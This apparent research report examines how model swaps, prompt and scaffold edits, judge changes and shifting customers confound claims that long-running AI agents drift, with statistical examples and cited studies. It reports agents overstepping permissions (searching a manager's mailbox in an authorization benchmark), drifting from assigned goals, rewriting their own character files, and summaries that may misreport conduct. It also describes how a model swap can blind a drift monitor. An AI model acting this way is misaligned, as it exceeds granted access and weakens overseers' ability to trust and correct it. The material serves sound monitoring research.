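# Changes to models, prompts and scaffolds during long AI agent runs, and why they confound claims of drift

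## What a long-running agent consists of, and what a claim of drift asserts

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, editing files and sending email. Some agents now run for months. For example, an agent that answers a shop's customer email might be switched to a newer model in month three and grant far fewer refunds in month five than in month one. The drop may be due to the agent's experiences during the run or to the new model, and the refund figures are consistent with both explanations.

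People who watch long runs tend to call such a change drift, and some say that the agent's values drifted. Whether the word fits depends on what else changed in the meantime, and over several months a lot usually does. The same ambiguity applies to public runs such as the AI radio stations of Andon Labs, a company that lets agents run small businesses.

### The working loop

A language model on its own keeps nothing between calls. It receives a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. The scaffold, also called a harness, carries information from one call to the next. It is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents work in roughly the same way.

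The scaffold first assembles a prompt. In Codex, this contains a system message, tool definitions, instructions, notes on permissions and the working folder, and then the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. Each new prompt therefore begins with the whole of the previous one. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, and the user's next request is added after everything that came before.

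The prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. Once the text passes a threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the conversation with a shorter list of items, and the agent continues from that list. The list includes an encrypted item that the operator cannot read. Other agents keep notes in files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues commands to create, edit or delete files in a memory directory, and the operator's application carries them out. In a later session, the model reads the files before it starts work. The agents in the AI Village, a long public experiment, also rely on written memory. The conversation, notes, memory files and summaries that an agent carries forward make up its accumulated history. By the fifth month of a run, little text from the first month may remain in that history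 word for word.

### Who controls which part

The configuration is everything set by the operator (whoever runs the agent) or the provider (whoever serves the model). Each controls some parts, and they share control of others.

| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the replies | The operator chooses it; the provider decides what it serves |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Control how random the replies are and how long the model reasons | The operator; the provider sets the defaults |
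| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before everything else the model reads | The operator; the provider may add text; some agents edit files that feed into it |
| Tools | Let the model act on the outside world | The operator, the provider, and third parties who run tool servers |
| Scaffold | Runs the loop | Its developer, through updates; the operator, if it is open to changes |
| Memory rules | Decide what the agent stores, summarises and deletes | The scaffold's developer and the operator |

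An operator can easily change more than intended. Codex ships with instructions written for each model, so an operator who switches models also switches instructions, unless a custom instruction file overrides them. The shop owner's one change in month three may therefore have been two changes. Bolin notes that tool servers can change their list of tools mid-conversation. When an operator turns on the memory tool, Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction to the system prompt to check the memory directory before doing anything else, along with a warning that the model's context might vanish at any moment.

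The agent itself makes some of these changes. OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, provides a template for SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's character. The template ends with a note that the file is the agent's "to evolve". OpenClaw includes the file in the system prompt on every turn, so each edit can change what the agent does next. For this reason, *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes measuring an agent's traits from successive versions of its files.

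Developers and separate processes can also write to an agent's history from outside. Anthropic's hosted agents have an optional process called dreaming, which goes over past sessions on a schedule and reorganises the agents' memories, either automatically or after a developer's review, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Developers can also roll a memory back to an earlier version or redact it, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains.

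These cases sort most cleanly by who wrote the text. Text that the agent wrote belongs to its history, even if the scaffold loads it into the system prompt, and text that the operator or provider wrote belongs to the configuration. A SOUL.md file that the agent rewrites is history, but an edit to the same file by its owner is a configuration change. For dreaming, the schedule and rules are configuration, and the resulting memories are history. When an operator deletes a memory by hand, the change fits neither category well. It is an intervention that anyone interpreting the run later needs to know about.

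### What has to stay constant

Behaviour at time t can now be written as a function of five things:

Bₜ = f(Mₜ, Pₜ, Sₜ, Hₜ, Eₜ)

M is the model with its settings, P the system prompt, S the scaffold with its tools and memory rules, H the accumulated history, and E the environment, which includes the customers, websites, prices and other agents the agent meets. The result is a distribution over actions, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that in some single-turn tests every answer was distinct at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the sampling is). Even at temperature 0, the lowest fraction of distinct answers was 0.09.

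A claim of drift attributes the change in B to H. For the shop's agent it asserts a difference between two quantities:

f(M₁, P₁, S₁, H₅, E₁) − f(M₁, P₁, S₁, H₁, E₁)

The term on the left is the refund rate the month-one agent would have with the month-five history. Nobody has observed this rate. The owner observed f(M₅, P₅, S₅, H₅, E₅), which equals the unobserved rate only if the other four terms stayed the same or their changes made no net difference to refunds. The new model is a confound, a second cause that varies with the one under study, so their effects cannot be separated. The environment can also be a confound. If the shop's customers began sending in weaker claims in month four, refunds would fall even if the agent had not changed.

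The terms are also not independent, because the loop produces the history. By month five, the history contains two months of text that the new model wrote. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) expresses this feedback as a formula in which the agent's next state depends on its current state, the task, events in the environment and the action it has just taken.

Tallam also ran a small experiment that isolates the history term. An agent built on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini handled five risky tasks, such as deciding whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete information, and a second model scored how strongly its replies showed a quick, decisive manner. With no memory and a self-description that stressed caution, the agent scored 2.0. A self-description that stressed decisiveness raised the score to 7.0, and it stayed at 7.0 when memory gathered under that description was added. When Tallam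 restored the cautious description but kept the memory, the score fell only to 5.4.

The first and last conditions have the same model and instructions and differ only in memory, which is the comparison a drift claim needs. The description alone moved the score by 5.0, the memory alone by 3.4, and both together by 5.0, so the separate effects of each cause don't add up to the total change. Tallam interprets the results as showing that about two-thirds of the shift survived the restoration. But the memory came from exchanges in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and no condition let the cautious agent gather the same memory. The users' preferences might have produced the score of 5.4 even without the earlier self-description.

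The effect of one part can also depend on another. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this under the same scaffold, so the resets no longer served a purpose.

### Values, style, skill and reliability

Even where history did cause a change, the agent's values may be unaffected. Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent pursues. If the shop's agent had come to put the shop's income ahead of fair treatment, one would expect the change to persist and to affect discounts and complaints as well as refunds. But refunds would also fall if its replies had become so curt that customers gave up (style), or if it had picked up a clumsy way of searching the order records and could no longer confirm claims (skill). The agent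 might also have a reliability problem, such as applying last year's refund policy even though it has this year's. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for such cases, where the agent acts on a stale fact although the current one is in its context.

Much of the work on memory drift concerns changes of this more modest kind. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. Repeated summarising turns this into a liking for spicy food and then a love of very spicy food, until the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. The agent is still trying to please the user but is wrong about what the user likes. Lam and colleagues use a separate term, goal drift, for a shift away from the original instructions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) counts how often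 biased memories lead an agent to choose worse settings when it calls a tool. The measure subtracts the degradation that occurs when memory is merely present, a sensible correction that is missing from many looser claims of drift.

What an agent writes about itself is weak evidence of its values. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, put 25 agents in a simulated world short of water and let them revise a profile of their own values and moral limits. In the pilot runs, the agents added 111 limits, 27 of them resolutions against self-deception. Ng and colleagues call such revisions identity drift, but say that they do not show a persistent new value or a change in conduct. An agent playing a ruthless character may add a rule to be kind because it is reacting to scarcity, because it is repeatedly prompted to compare its old and new profiles, or because it is falling back on the helpfulness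 that the model's developer trained into it. Ng and colleagues have not yet run the version without assigned characters, which could help separate these explanations.

### Rival uses of the word

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) defines drift broadly as the progressive degradation of an agent's behaviour, decisions and coordination with other agents over long interactions. He distinguishes semantic drift (outputs move away from the original intent), coordination drift (agents that work together fall into conflict or duplicate work) and behavioural drift (strategies appear that were absent at the start). He measures drift by combining twelve indicators into an Agent Stability Index and comparing each stretch of a run with its first 20 interactions. He counts drift as detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive 50-interaction windows.

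Rath reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and affects 53.2% of financial-analysis workflows by interaction 500, and that task success drops from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures all come from 847 simulated workflows, in which Rath modelled the behavioural characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. They don't measure how often deployed agents drift. Rath discloses the simulation in the abstract, but the discussion refers to "our data" and to observation windows of 18 months, so a reader who starts there could easily mistake the numbers for field results. Two of the simulation results also need careful interpretation. The figure of 73 interactions uses a looser threshold, 0.85, than the definition does. Drifting systems are also reported to need about three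 times as much human intervention, but this is partly a result of how drift is measured, because the index already includes the intervention rate.

Rath also stresses that drift happens without any update to the model's parameters. An author can stipulate this in a simulation, but someone would have to check it in an 18-month deployment.

Other authors use "drift" for things that need not involve change over months. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that oversteps its permissions within a single task, such as one that has to draft a follow-up email and searches a manager's mailbox for extra material. Each of the 648 test cases contains a permitted route and a tempting shortcut, and a run counts as drift as soon as one tool call exceeds the agent's permissions. The more capable of the 13 models did this in 43 to 61% of runs. Cao and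 colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how common the problem is in ordinary use. The typical breach, collecting too much data, comes early in a run, so the benchmark measures how far an agent departs from its permissions, which has little to do with how long it runs. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) uses "drift" to mean a loss of information between one prompt and the next while every component reports success.

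Experiments on goals use "drift" more narrowly, tying it to the agent's history. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) replaced the earlier phase of a run with one message that repeated a single token, and goal drift was low. Drift was higher when the earlier user messages stayed and random sentences replaced the agent's replies. This suggests that drift comes more from imitating patterns in the history than from the history's length. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. The prompt changed here too, but deliberately and at a known step. Recent models resisted drift better in the original stock-trading setting but remained susceptible when their context showed them pursuing the opposite goal. *DriftGuard* (2026) measures a memory's causal effect on the agent's next action by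 comparing paired runs that differ in one respect.

"Drift" also has a wider, operational meaning. *SemaClaw* (2026) counts it as identity drift when a user, another agent or an automated process keeps modifying an agent's character file, so that, for example, an agent still listed as "code-reviewer" has become a general assistant. This wider meaning has older roots. Rath lists configuration drift, in which settings gradually move away from their intended state, among the known problems of ordinary software. People who monitor machine-learning systems also use "drift" for changes in the incoming data, which is part of the system's environment rather than its configuration.

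An operations team has good reason to call any change in an agent's behavior drift, even one caused by a vendor's model update. The shop's customers lose their refunds whatever the cause, and an alarm raised only after a diagnosis would come too late. A researcher who studies value drift has to exclude changes caused by the update, because the remedy and the risk depend on the cause. If the new model caused the change, the owner can go back to the old one or test the next one before switching, but every other agent moved to the new model may show the same change at once. If the agent's history caused it, the problem may remain in the memory files after the owner restores the old model, and any agent that runs long enough could be at risk even if nobody has changed anything.

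From here on, "drift" means only a change in an agent's behaviour caused by its accumulated history while its configuration stays fixed. "Apparent drift" means any change over time whose cause nobody has yet established. The shop's missing refunds are apparent drift until someone runs the old model on the month-five memory or finds another way to separate the two causes.

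## How a configuration change can imitate, hide or distort drift

Even a daily record may not show why an agent's behaviour changed. The owner of another imaginary shop agent observes it for 60 days. Its instructions limit discounts, but it exceeds the limit in 5% of requests under model A and 15% under model B. The owner replaces A with B on day 30. Nothing else changes, and the agent's history doesn't influence its discounts under either model, so the agent does not drift.

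### A step read as a trend

The owner fits a straight line to the 60 daily rates. The usual method, least squares, sets the slope to the covariance of day and rate divided by the variance of the days. For a run of T days with a step of height h in the middle, the covariance is hT/8 and the variance is T²/12, so

slope = (hT/8) / (T²/12) = 1.5h/T

Here h is 10 percentage points and T is 60 days, which gives a slope of 0.25 points a day. Over the whole run, the line rises 15 points, from 2.5% to 17.5%. The agent never had either rate, and its actual rate was constant within each half. The line still accounts for three-quarters of the variance in this series, so a good fit does not show that the rate changed gradually.

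The size of the error depends on when the swap happens. If the swap causes a step of size h after a fraction p of a run of length T, the fitted slope is 6p(1 − p)h/T. In a 60-day run with a 10-point step, a swap on day 10 gives a fitted rise of 8.3 points over the run, and a swap anywhere between about day 13 and day 47 gives a fitted rise larger than the step.

A configuration change can also mislead monitors that compare an agent with its own earlier behaviour. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a scheme that checks an agent's reasoning against a reference path from its validation. A new model version makes that reference meaningless, so the monitor may raise false alarms or give false reassurance. The scheme therefore requires the operator to suspend the agent, discard the reference and build a new one. This deals with the false alarms, but if the agent keeps its memory, any drift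 that built up before the swap becomes part of the new reference, and the monitor can't detect it.

### Drift that a swap conceals or exaggerates

Now suppose that history does raise the discount rate, by 0.2 percentage points a day, or 12 points over 60 days, from a starting rate of 10%. By day 30 the rate is 16%. The owner then switches to a stricter model, which lowers the rate by 12 points to 4%, and the drift continues until the rate is back at 10% on day 60.

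The agent drifted towards more discounts throughout the run, but comparing the start with the end shows no change. The average of the second half is 6 points below that of the first, and a fitted line also falls by 6 points, so by both measures the agent appears to have improved. The table compares this case with the original example and a third one, in which a little drift accompanies a large step. All figures are in percentage points.

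| Series, with a swap on day 30 | Actual drift over 60 days | Start to end | First-half average to second-half average | Fitted line over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift; the swap adds 10 | 0 | +10 | +10 | +15 |
| Drift of 0.2 a day; the swap removes 12 | +12 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Drift of 0.05 a day; the swap adds 10 | +3 | +13 | +11.5 | +18 |

In every row, the slope within each half recovers the drift, but none of the summaries in the table does. Segmented regression, one of the study designs discussed later, uses this slope. The calculation assumes that the same history affects both models equally. If old notes influence the new model less, the two halves will have different slopes and neither will describe the whole run.

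### Gradual rollouts

A swap can also be gradual. Suppose that after day 10 the scaffold sends an additional 2.5% of all requests to model B each day, until B handles all of them from day 50. The discount rate then rises by 0.25 percentage points a day for 40 days. The straight line gave the same slope for the sudden swap, but here the daily rates lie along the line, with no visible jump. Plotting the discount rate separately for each model would show two flat lines, at 5% and 15%.

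The owner can do this only if the log records which model answered each request, and providers may not supply that information. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update model weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing the address that customers' software calls.

Evaluators of public programmes have long dealt with slow rollouts. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) discusses a study of Oregon's compulsory training for people who serve alcohol. The training began in December 1986, but only about 20% of servers had completed it by the end of 1987 and about 40% by the end of 1988. The researchers therefore related traffic crashes to the proportion of trained servers rather than to the date of the law. The shop could likewise relate discounts to the share of requests that B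 handles.

Sorting the results by model can still fail if the models share a memory, because they may influence each other. If model A reads notes that model B wrote, A's rate may rise as well, and sorting will no longer produce two flat lines. The Oregon researchers suspected a similar influence among bar staff, where one trained server in a large bar might make little difference while colleagues carried on as before.

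### Delayed effects

Suppose the shop's memory rules keep each note for 20 days. Model B writes notes in favor of generous exceptions, but it follows whichever practice most notes in memory support. After the swap on day 30, most notes still come from A, so the discount rate stays at 5%. Around day 40, B's notes become the majority and the rate jumps to 15%. Because the swap affects the rate only after about ten days, an owner would miss the connection by checking the rate only around the swap or by looking for a configuration change only around day 40.

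The rate stayed low for those ten days because of carry-over, meaning that history written under the old configuration still influenced behaviour under the new one. The later jump counts as drift, but the swap determined what went into the history that caused it, and an agent left on model A would not have changed. The jump is evidence about how model B behaves once it has filled a memory with its own notes, but it does not show that 60 days of work would make agents in general more generous.

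Shadish and colleagues describe a comparable delay in a study of alcohol warning labels. A US law required the labels from November 1989, and the researchers tracked drinking among pregnant women at a Detroit clinic. Awareness of the labels did not rise until March 1990, and the researchers estimated statistically that a small effect began about seven months after the law took effect. Shops were still selling unlabelled bottles in the meantime. Shadish and colleagues note that a longer delay makes more alternative explanations plausible, unless theory predicts its length.

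An agent's operator may be in a better position than the Detroit researchers. If the memory rules state how long notes last, the operator can predict before looking at the data that an effect should appear between day 30 and day 50. The operator can't predict such a window from the rules if the memory summarises old notes instead of deleting them.

### Small changes that add up

An apparent decline may also consist of several steps, each too small to see. Suppose the shop agent handles 95% of requests correctly at the start. Every ten days the owner changes something: a shorter system prompt, less reasoning, a different order-lookup tool, a tighter limit on notes and finally a newer model. Each change lowers that share by 2 points, so by the last ten days the agent handles 85% correctly.

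With 40 requests a day, each ten-day stretch contains 400. The standard error of the difference between neighbouring stretches is then about 2 points, as large as the effect of a single change, so a before-and-after check of each change will usually find no significant effect. The 10-point difference between the first and last stretches is nearly five standard errors, and a straight line accounts for 97% of the variance in the underlying rates. The owner has good evidence of a steady decline but hardly any that a particular change caused it, which makes drift an attractive explanation. The decline that users reported in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is discussed below with edits to instructions and memory handling.

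An accelerating decline in stability is not a reliable sign of drift either. In Rath's simulation, the stability index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400, which Rath says suggests a feedback loop. In a real deployment, the decline would also accelerate if configuration changes became more frequent or more harmful.

### Changes made because behaviour looked bad

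In these examples, the dates of the changes did not depend on the agent's behaviour. In practice, operators often make changes after a bad week, which can produce an apparent rise in problems followed by a recovery, even if the agent itself never changed.

Suppose an agent exceeds the discount limit in 5% of requests throughout, with no swap and no drift. At 280 requests a week, it grants 14 excess discounts on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. The owner decides to edit the prompt after any week with 20 or more. About 7% of weeks reach that number by chance, so the owner has a roughly 45% chance of editing the prompt within eight weeks. If the count reaches 21 and the edit has no effect, the expected count for the following week is still 14, a third lower.

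This is regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually partly due to luck, which is unlikely to repeat in the next one. The effect also works backwards in time, so the weeks before the bad one average about 14 too. The owner sees a rise, an edit and a fall, and may well conclude that the agent drifted until a better prompt corrected it. Campbell and Kenny (1999), in *A Primer on Regression Artifacts*, warn that statistical experts misread regression to the mean as easily as anyone else.

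A well-known case from road safety began in 1955, when 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, the most in any year of the decade so far. That December the governor announced that every convicted speeder would lose their licence for at least 30 days. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and he declared the programme worthwhile. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), Campbell and Ross examined the figures from 1951 to 1959. The largest change was the rise just before the crackdown, and the fall after it was less than half as large. It seemed plausible that the high figure had prompted the crackdown, in which case a lower figure was likely to follow anyway. Rhode Island, one of the neighbouring states they used for comparison, had an even larger drop in its death rate in 1956.

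But Connecticut's rate kept falling through 1959 while Rhode Island's rose again, and regression does not easily explain a gap that keeps widening. Campbell and Ross concluded that the effect remained unproven, not that the crackdown had failed. They also pointed out that a series with a trend regresses towards its trend line, so one record can contain both a real trend and a chance recovery. A shop agent might be drifting slowly upwards and still have a better week after a useless edit.

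Campbell and Ross contrast the crackdown with a tornado, whose timing does not depend on the figures an analyst later examines. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a provider retiring a model on a date announced months earlier. A swap forced by that date is easier to interpret than one the owner made because the agent's behaviour was alarming. For changes that did follow bad behaviour, *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* suggests a comparison with periods when nobody intervened. The owner can look up earlier weeks with 20 or more excess discounts and see how often the count fell without an edit.

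### Changes in the measurement

Everything above assumes that the recorded rate is the agent's real rate. In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, Shadish and colleagues list threats to internal validity, or reasons an apparent cause may not have produced the effect. Three are especially relevant here. Instrumentation is a change in the measuring instrument, history is an outside event that coincides with the supposed cause, and maturation is change that comes naturally with time, such as growing older or more experienced.

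The textbook mainly concerns people who want to know whether a programme worked, and for them maturation is a nuisance. In a drift claim, maturation is the hypothesis, since the claim is that the agent changes with experience, and a model swap is a threat of the kind called history. Instrumentation is a threat in both settings.

Many operators use a second language model as a judge to score an agent's behaviour. Suppose the shop agent exceeds the limit in 10% of requests throughout. If the old judge flags 50% of these cases and a new judge flags 90%, the recorded rate rises from 5% to 9% although the agent has not changed.

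A newer version of a judge model can be more lenient than the old one, so operators cannot correct for a version change by assuming that newer judges are stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that older and newer versions of three openly available models gave to the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a small test set, but on a larger pool the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a separate justification for each one.

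A monitor that relied on a judge like the newer Mistral model could report that a drifting agent was perfectly stable. The fault was specific to the material, since the same model could still tell good from bad in 48 code-review items. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend testing a new judge on about 200 scoring calls from the relevant domain before relying on it. Their experiments did not involve transcripts of long agent runs, where the size of the shifts may differ. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied other judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* and likewise found that upgrades are not interchangeable. Only one of the upgrades they tested, from a very small Qwen3 model to a slightly larger one, brought a robust gain.

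*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in the judge that scores an agent. The operator sets aside a fixed set of human-scored items, and the current judge re-scores them at regular intervals. The agent's behaviour cannot affect these items, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores suggests that the judge has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of data streams that contained no change.

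Li's method distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the "system", which is the whole agent. A verdict of "system" therefore doesn't show whether a new model or the agent's accumulated history caused the change.

Record-keeping can also change when no judge is involved. Campbell and Ross cite recorded suicides in Prussia, which rose 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the civil service took over the records from local police. They add that administrative reforms often change record-keeping at the same time. A scaffold update that gives an agent a new tool and also logs its actions more fully creates the same problem. Shadish and colleagues advise keeping the old measure alongside the new one for a while so that researchers can calibrate one against the other.

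Changing which transcripts the owner reads can also change the measured rate of excess discounts. If the owner reads a random sample for 30 days and then only long conversations, in which excess discounts are three times as common, the measured rate rises from 5% to 15% on day 30, and the record looks just like the one from the model swap. A configuration change can also affect how agents report their own behavior. In the Detroit study, women may have reported drinking less because publicity made it embarrassing to admit. Similarly, an instruction to respect the discount limit could change what an agent writes in its daily summary more than it changes the discounts.

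### Changes in the people and events the agent meets

The same record can also arise when neither the agent nor the measurement changes. Suppose the agent exceeds the limit in 5% of ordinary requests and in 25% of requests that mention a competitor's lower price. On day 30 a bargain-hunting website advises shoppers to mention such a price, and from then on half of all customers do. The overall rate becomes (5% + 25%)/2, or 15%, because the mix of requests has changed, although the agent treats each kind of request as it did before.

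If customers discover the trick one by one, the rate climbs gradually and looks more like drift. Shadish and colleagues would count such a trend as maturation, but here the customers are the ones learning. In both versions, the rate for each of the two kinds of request would stay flat. To see this, the owner has to think of separating the requests, and the transcripts must contain enough detail to do so.

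### When a logged change did not cause the shift

Attributing every shift in behaviour to the nearest configuration change is equally mistaken. An owner who blames the model swap is also making a causal claim, and showing that the swap came first does not establish it.

When an operator changes the configuration often, drift can follow a change by coincidence. If the operator makes a change every five days and suspects any change from the preceding three days, a shift caused entirely by the agent's history would have a 60% chance of appearing to follow a configuration change. Searching systematically doesn't remove the problem, because false positives become more likely as the number of tests grows. Shadish and colleagues calculate that twenty significance tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one, and fifty tests have a 92% chance. The risk also grows if the analyst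 chooses the starting date of a slow rollout after seeing where the curve bends.

Drift may also cause a configuration change. An agent's discounts might drift from 5% to 11% over 30 days, leading its alarmed owner to replace the model. Someone who later sees both the rise and the new model in the log could wrongly conclude that the replacement caused the rise.

Inferring an unrecorded change is riskier still. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a measure of coupling that averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June. Both sets of runs used the same protocol and the same dated GPT-4o model name, and the paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a fault in the scoring code could also produce zero every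 time, even with the same protocol and model name. When Zhang and Yang's Mistral judge gave nearly identical scores, they checked that the software had read all 252 of its replies correctly before they blamed the model.

A convincing attribution usually needs a more specific prediction than "something changed around then". In March 1974 the telephone company Cincinnati Bell began charging 20 cents for calls to local directory assistance. According to Shadish and colleagues, those calls dropped sharply at once, while calls to long-distance directory assistance, which the new charge did not cover, did not change. An outside event that made people look up fewer numbers should have reduced both. The shop owner could look for a similar contrast if the agent had switched models only for email and kept model A for live chat. If excess discounts rose on day 30 in email alone, the new model would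 be a much more likely cause than if they rose in both. If the whole agent switched at once, the two-by-two test described later can supply the missing comparison by running each model with each history.

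## Replacing the model while the memory stays

The owner may only have to change one name in a settings file to move the shop's agent from model A to model B. From the next call on, different weights produce the replies. Other settings tend to change too, because each model has its own defaults for sampling and reasoning effort, its own context window and sometimes its own API format for messages and tool calls.

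Even a controlled experiment may not keep everything except the model constant. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through coding tasks and kept the scaffold, tools and prompts the same. But they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the provider's default sampling settings with high reasoning effort, so a switch from Haiku to Opus changed more than the weights.

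Changing providers can also remove part of the agent's history. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that the service running a DeepSeek model discarded the reasoning attached to earlier turns, so they had to put it back as ordinary text. The standard interfaces of Claude, GPT and Gemini do not return the models' raw reasoning, so an operator who switches away from one of them can pass on a record of the agent's actions but not its full reasoning.

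When model B replaces model A and everything else stays in place, B takes over the memory files, the chat history, the email account, the open tasks and any promises that A made to customers.

### The first turn

On its first turn, B receives a prompt that A mostly wrote. Chat formats label each message with a role, such as user or assistant, but not a model name, so A's replies look like B's own earlier replies. In the basic version of the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, B received no message about the change. B then continues a text that may contain hundreds of examples of how the assistant handled requests for discounts.

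B's context contains far fewer of these examples if the scaffold starts a new session from notes or summarises the conversation at the swap. In other versions of the experiment, the new model received either a summary or no history, along with a message that a previous agent had worked on the task. An operator's log might record all of these as "model changed", although the new model's input differs greatly between them.

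### Reset, continuation or something new

Suppose A exceeded the discount limit in 5% of requests, and B would by now be exceeding it in 15% if it had run the shop from the first day. If behaviour resets, the rate jumps to 15% at the swap. If B continues A's pattern, the rate stays near 5%, and only the model name in the log changes. B might also do something neither model does alone, such as exceeding the limit in 25% of requests because it reads A's notes about exceptions more literally than A did.

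Choi and colleagues use a ratio that places a result on this scale:

share carried over = (B with A's history − B with its own history) / (A with its own history − B with its own history)

A share of 0 means a reset and 1 means full continuation. If B's rate after the swap is 7%, the share is (7 − 15)/(5 − 15), or 0.8. If it is 25%, the share is −1. A share below 0 or above 1 means that B's rate after the swap is outside the range between the two models' own rates. The share becomes unstable when those own rates are close, so Choi and colleagues exclude comparisons where they are too close.

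The shop's log doesn't show what B's rate would be with its own history, because B never ran the shop alone. If the rate rises from 5% to 15% when B replaces A, the owner can't tell whether 15% is B's own rate, or whether B's own rate is 25% and the history inherited from A is keeping it halfway there.

### How much carries over

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of changing models mid-conversation. In the study, one model wrote all but the last turn of a conversation and another wrote the last. The researchers tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. One benchmark asks questions about a passage. The other, Multi-IF, adds formatting and wording requirements over three turns and counts a success only if the model meets all of them. Compared with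 having one model write the whole conversation, switching made a statistically significant difference in 16 of 72 pairings on the passage questions and 18 of 72 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark.

Ganz and colleagues tested longer runs on 500 real software problems. They switched between a cheaper and a stronger model at seven different points and compared the results with each model working alone on the same tasks. The following are the ratios for some results from both studies.

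| Swap and measure | Old model alone | New model alone | New model with the old one's history | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek v3.2, Multi-IF success (Khraishi and colleagues) | 33.3% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini to Gemini 3 Flash, Multi-IF success (same study) | 43.4% | 50.0% | 43.9% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7, coding tasks solved (Ganz and colleagues) | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 0.54 |
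| Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5-mini, Multi-IF success (Khraishi and colleagues) | 35.9% | 43.4% | 49.5% | −0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7, cost per coding task (Ganz and colleagues) | $0.40 | $0.72 | $1.61 | −2.8 |

All three outcomes occur. But the Multi-IF rows are among the clearest of 72 pairings, so a repeat would probably give less extreme ratios. The success rate also depends partly on how well the old model met the early requirements, and some of what looks like an adopted habit may be the old model's mistakes.

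The length of Haiku's history explains the cost in the last row. On these tasks, Haiku alone took 80 steps on average and Opus alone took 31. After the swap, Opus had to process Haiku's long history at Opus prices on every call, and each call cost 2.2 times as much as when Opus received a summary that Haiku had written. A spending log would show a pattern that neither model has alone, even if Opus had no new tendency.

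Success rates and costs are only indirect evidence of habits. Choi and colleagues measured habits more directly, in tasks that ran over several sessions. In one task, the agent bought six compatible products under a shared budget, one per session. The researchers changed the model after about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the sessions and measured features of its behaviour, such as the length of its search queries and how often its reasoning mentioned the budget. With its own history, the larger of two Qwen models mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one. With the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model did both more often when it took over from the larger one. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model continuing another model's conversation also took on that model's style, which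 was still visible six turns later.

These effects may arise because the new model inherits the earlier model's successes or failures rather than its habits. To test this, Choi and colleagues repeated the performance comparison using only runs in which both histories had the same outcome in every earlier session. The new model still generally did better after taking over from a stronger model and worse after a weaker one, but the effects were smaller.

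How much the old model's history influences the new model depends on how the scaffold passes it on. Removing the old model's reasoning or summarising its sessions made the new model behave more like itself. In web-search tasks, where the scaffold summarised long histories anyway, most behaviours moved back towards the new model's own pattern after the first summary. On a long run, the old model's influence may therefore fade at the next compaction, some time after the swap, and the change in behaviour will look unconnected to the swap.

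The files one model leaves behind can affect the next model even without the conversation history. When Ganz and colleagues gave Opus only the task and the code that Haiku had edited, it solved 72.4% of the tasks, more than with the full history but fewer than the 79.2% it solved alone.

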